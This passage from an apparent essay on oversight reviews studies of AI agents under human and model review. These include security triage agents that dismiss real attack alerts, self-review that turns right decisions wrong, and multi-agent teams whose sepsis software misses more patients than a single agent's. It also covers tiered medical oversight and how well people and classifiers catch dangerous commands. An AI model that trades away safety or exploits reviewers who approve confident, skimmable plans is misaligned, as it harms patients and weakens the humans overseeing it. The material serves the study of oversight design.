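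Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals could produce agents that write confident, skimmable plans, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to judge a search engine's results, while they have to authorize an agent's actions as they happen. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to do it.

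On roles, they recommend that reviewers have the expertise to judge the work, that they not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The second recommendation conflicts with the most common arrangement, in which the person who approves an agent's actions also wants its task finished. But a separate reviewer knows less about what the user asked for, and people catch more unsafe requests when they can see the original instruction. So separate review seems best suited to a few consequential changes, where somebody can take the time to explain the task.

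They also suggest that the reviewer record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The same practice could work between two people. A senior engineer who has to assess a change before learning that a colleague approved it cannot simply take the colleague's word.

### AI models on first-tier triage

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five common ways of organizing an AI model to do a Tier 1 analyst's job. They replayed the records of a computer network under attack for four days and gave the model 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The model could search the network's records before dismissing or escalating each alert. The best of the five approaches wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%.

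The model was especially likely to dismiss a real attack when its searches found nothing. In those cases, it dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts under four of the five approaches. It tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, but an empty result can also mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Under all five approaches, the model ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, even though a dismissed alert received no further review.

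Two of the approaches had the model review its own decisions. In one, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In the other, where the model wrote questions to check its decisions, the review corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. A manager who knew only that each alert had been checked a second time would have thought these approaches safer.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates the roles. One agent plans the investigation and commits to a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge rules on the evidence. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. The judge corrected 31 proposed decisions and changed no correct decision to a wrong one.

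The improvement is striking, but the test was narrow. Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. Nobody should use such a filter on a real network, where harmless alerts of that kind would also occur, but its score shows how little variety the test contained. The finding about self-review is probably safer to generalize than the 3.1% figure.

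### A hospital hierarchy made of models

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges AI models in three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, to judge whether medical requests and answers are safe. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether it recommends escalation. If any agent or the tier as a whole recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or return it with comments. A last agent reads everything and makes the final decision. Unlike most of the human chains in earlier sections, this one records reasons at every step.

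The system beat the alternatives on four of five tests. On one about medical triage, it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the next best method. That test counts an answer as correct if it matches a specified ethical value, so a higher score does not mean that more patients would have recovered.

Kim and colleagues' results on where to put the best reviewers are more useful. Removing the first tier reduced safety the most, although this also removed more reviewers than removing the third tier, since the first had three agents and the third only one. Putting the most capable models in the first tier and weaker ones above was nearly as safe as using the most capable models everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. Security operations centres usually put their most junior analysts on the first tier. The results fit the earlier argument that a mistaken dismissal at the bottom of a chain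 is the hardest to recover from.

The system can also ask a human clinician for help. It often did so even when its agents were confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. This is consistent with the acceptance rule, under which a large possible loss justifies asking for help despite that confidence. In a small additional study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on triage from 40% to 60%. The clinicians evidently knew something the models did not, but the system still got four in ten cases wrong with their help.

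### Naming one agent responsible for safety

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, which raises the question of whether the agents check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents built on the same model. In the team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The software could not meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents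 therefore had to choose which target to miss.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. With two other recent models the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weakest it was 5 points or less. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

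Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and telling programmers to escalate concerns to the manager. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task.

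Safety improved most when one programmer was named safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The lead alone worked well with some models and unevenly with others. With both measures, teams were nearly as safe as the single agent on the sepsis task with every model, and on the news task with every model except one.

Srinivasan and colleagues favour *diffusion of responsibility* as the explanation, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, a single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 percentage points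 to 4.

This analysis shows only a correlation. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence for every judgment, but the outcome may still have affected what it looked for, as it does with human investigators. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic. The single agent's choice was only a benchmark, since both goals were legitimate and a team that saved more money was not simply malfunctioning.

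The social shirking Sagan described among guards is a close human parallel. But the lead in this study outranked nobody. It was an ordinary programmer with a clear duty and the power to act on it. Escalating to the manager, who did outrank the programmers, had not closed the gap. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had a similar effect with the model that showed the clearest gap.

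### Adding people above the person who approves

The arithmetic of layered review is much the same for agents. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two such reviewers who made mistakes independently would together stop about 25%. If the second accepted 80% of the first's approvals without looking, they would stop about 16%. It would take 16 independent reviewers to match the classifier's 89%.

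A senior colleague may well do better than the paid testers in that experiment. Suppose he catches half of the dangerous actions he examines. If he examines everything the first reviewer approved, the two stop 57% of dangerous actions, but if he examines only one in five, they stop 22%, less than two ordinary reviewers who both look. So for a company considering senior sign-off, the senior person's time to read the changes matters at least as much as his skill.

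### Can a model earn a track record?

The older evidence gives too pessimistic a view of AI in one respect. A person may never encounter the 300 real attacks needed to show a miss rate below 1%, but a company can test a reviewing model on 300 planted ones in an afternoon. Trust in a model could therefore rest on tested performance in a way that trust in a person rarely can. Current guidance on agents often recommends a similar approach, supervising an agent closely at first and giving it more freedom as it proves reliable.

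The main objection is that the record becomes outdated when the vendor updates the model. An experienced nurse changes little over a weekend, but a new version of a model may make different mistakes under the same name. A company can respond by treating each version as a new employee and repeating the tests, which takes few resources. This works for the mistakes that the tests cover, but less well when the job changes too, because a model's results on one task, or alone, may be a poor guide to how it behaves on another task or in a team. In Srinivasan's study, for example, Mythos Preview had both the largest and the smallest gap. A company would have to test the whole arrangement of agents, tools and reviewers, and repeat the tests whenever it changed any of them.

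A reviewing model may also share the blind spots of the model it reviews. If both learned from similar data, both may treat the same dangerous command as routine, an example of Sagan's common-mode error. But the studies above suggest that shared reasoning can be a bigger problem than a shared model. In the triage benchmark, a challenger and a judge improved the investigator's decisions even though all three used the same model, because they worked separately. In Srinivasan's study, the model that let harm pass in a team had handled it better alone, so a blind spot cannot be the whole explanation.

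Separation cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. A different model or a person might correct it, although Anthropic's testers caught few of the commands that its classifier missed. A fixed rule from an administrator is more dependable for the few actions it can describe, because nobody has to recognize the danger at the time.

Agents can also act faster than anyone can escalate. The engineer at Nuro started an agent at ten one evening, and it worked until five. If it acted every ten seconds, it would have taken about 2,500 actions while he was presumably asleep. In missile warning, such speed forces people to decide within minutes, but most agents can wait. A programming agent that pauses until morning delays its owner's work but does no other harm. The Nuro agent's night of work ended in three proposed code changes, which a person could review before any took effect.

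Waiting for a person's approval helps only if the actions that need it are flagged before the agent takes them. This can be hard because sending a tip to the police through a web form can look much like any other click. Waiting can also be dangerous, as when an agent defends a network during an attack. For such cases, the people in charge could decide beforehand which steps the agent may take alone, starting with those they can easily reverse, such as disconnecting a laptop. A person would still have to approve shutting down a hospital's servers, even if the attack continues in the meantime, because a mistaken shutdown may do more damage than the intruder.
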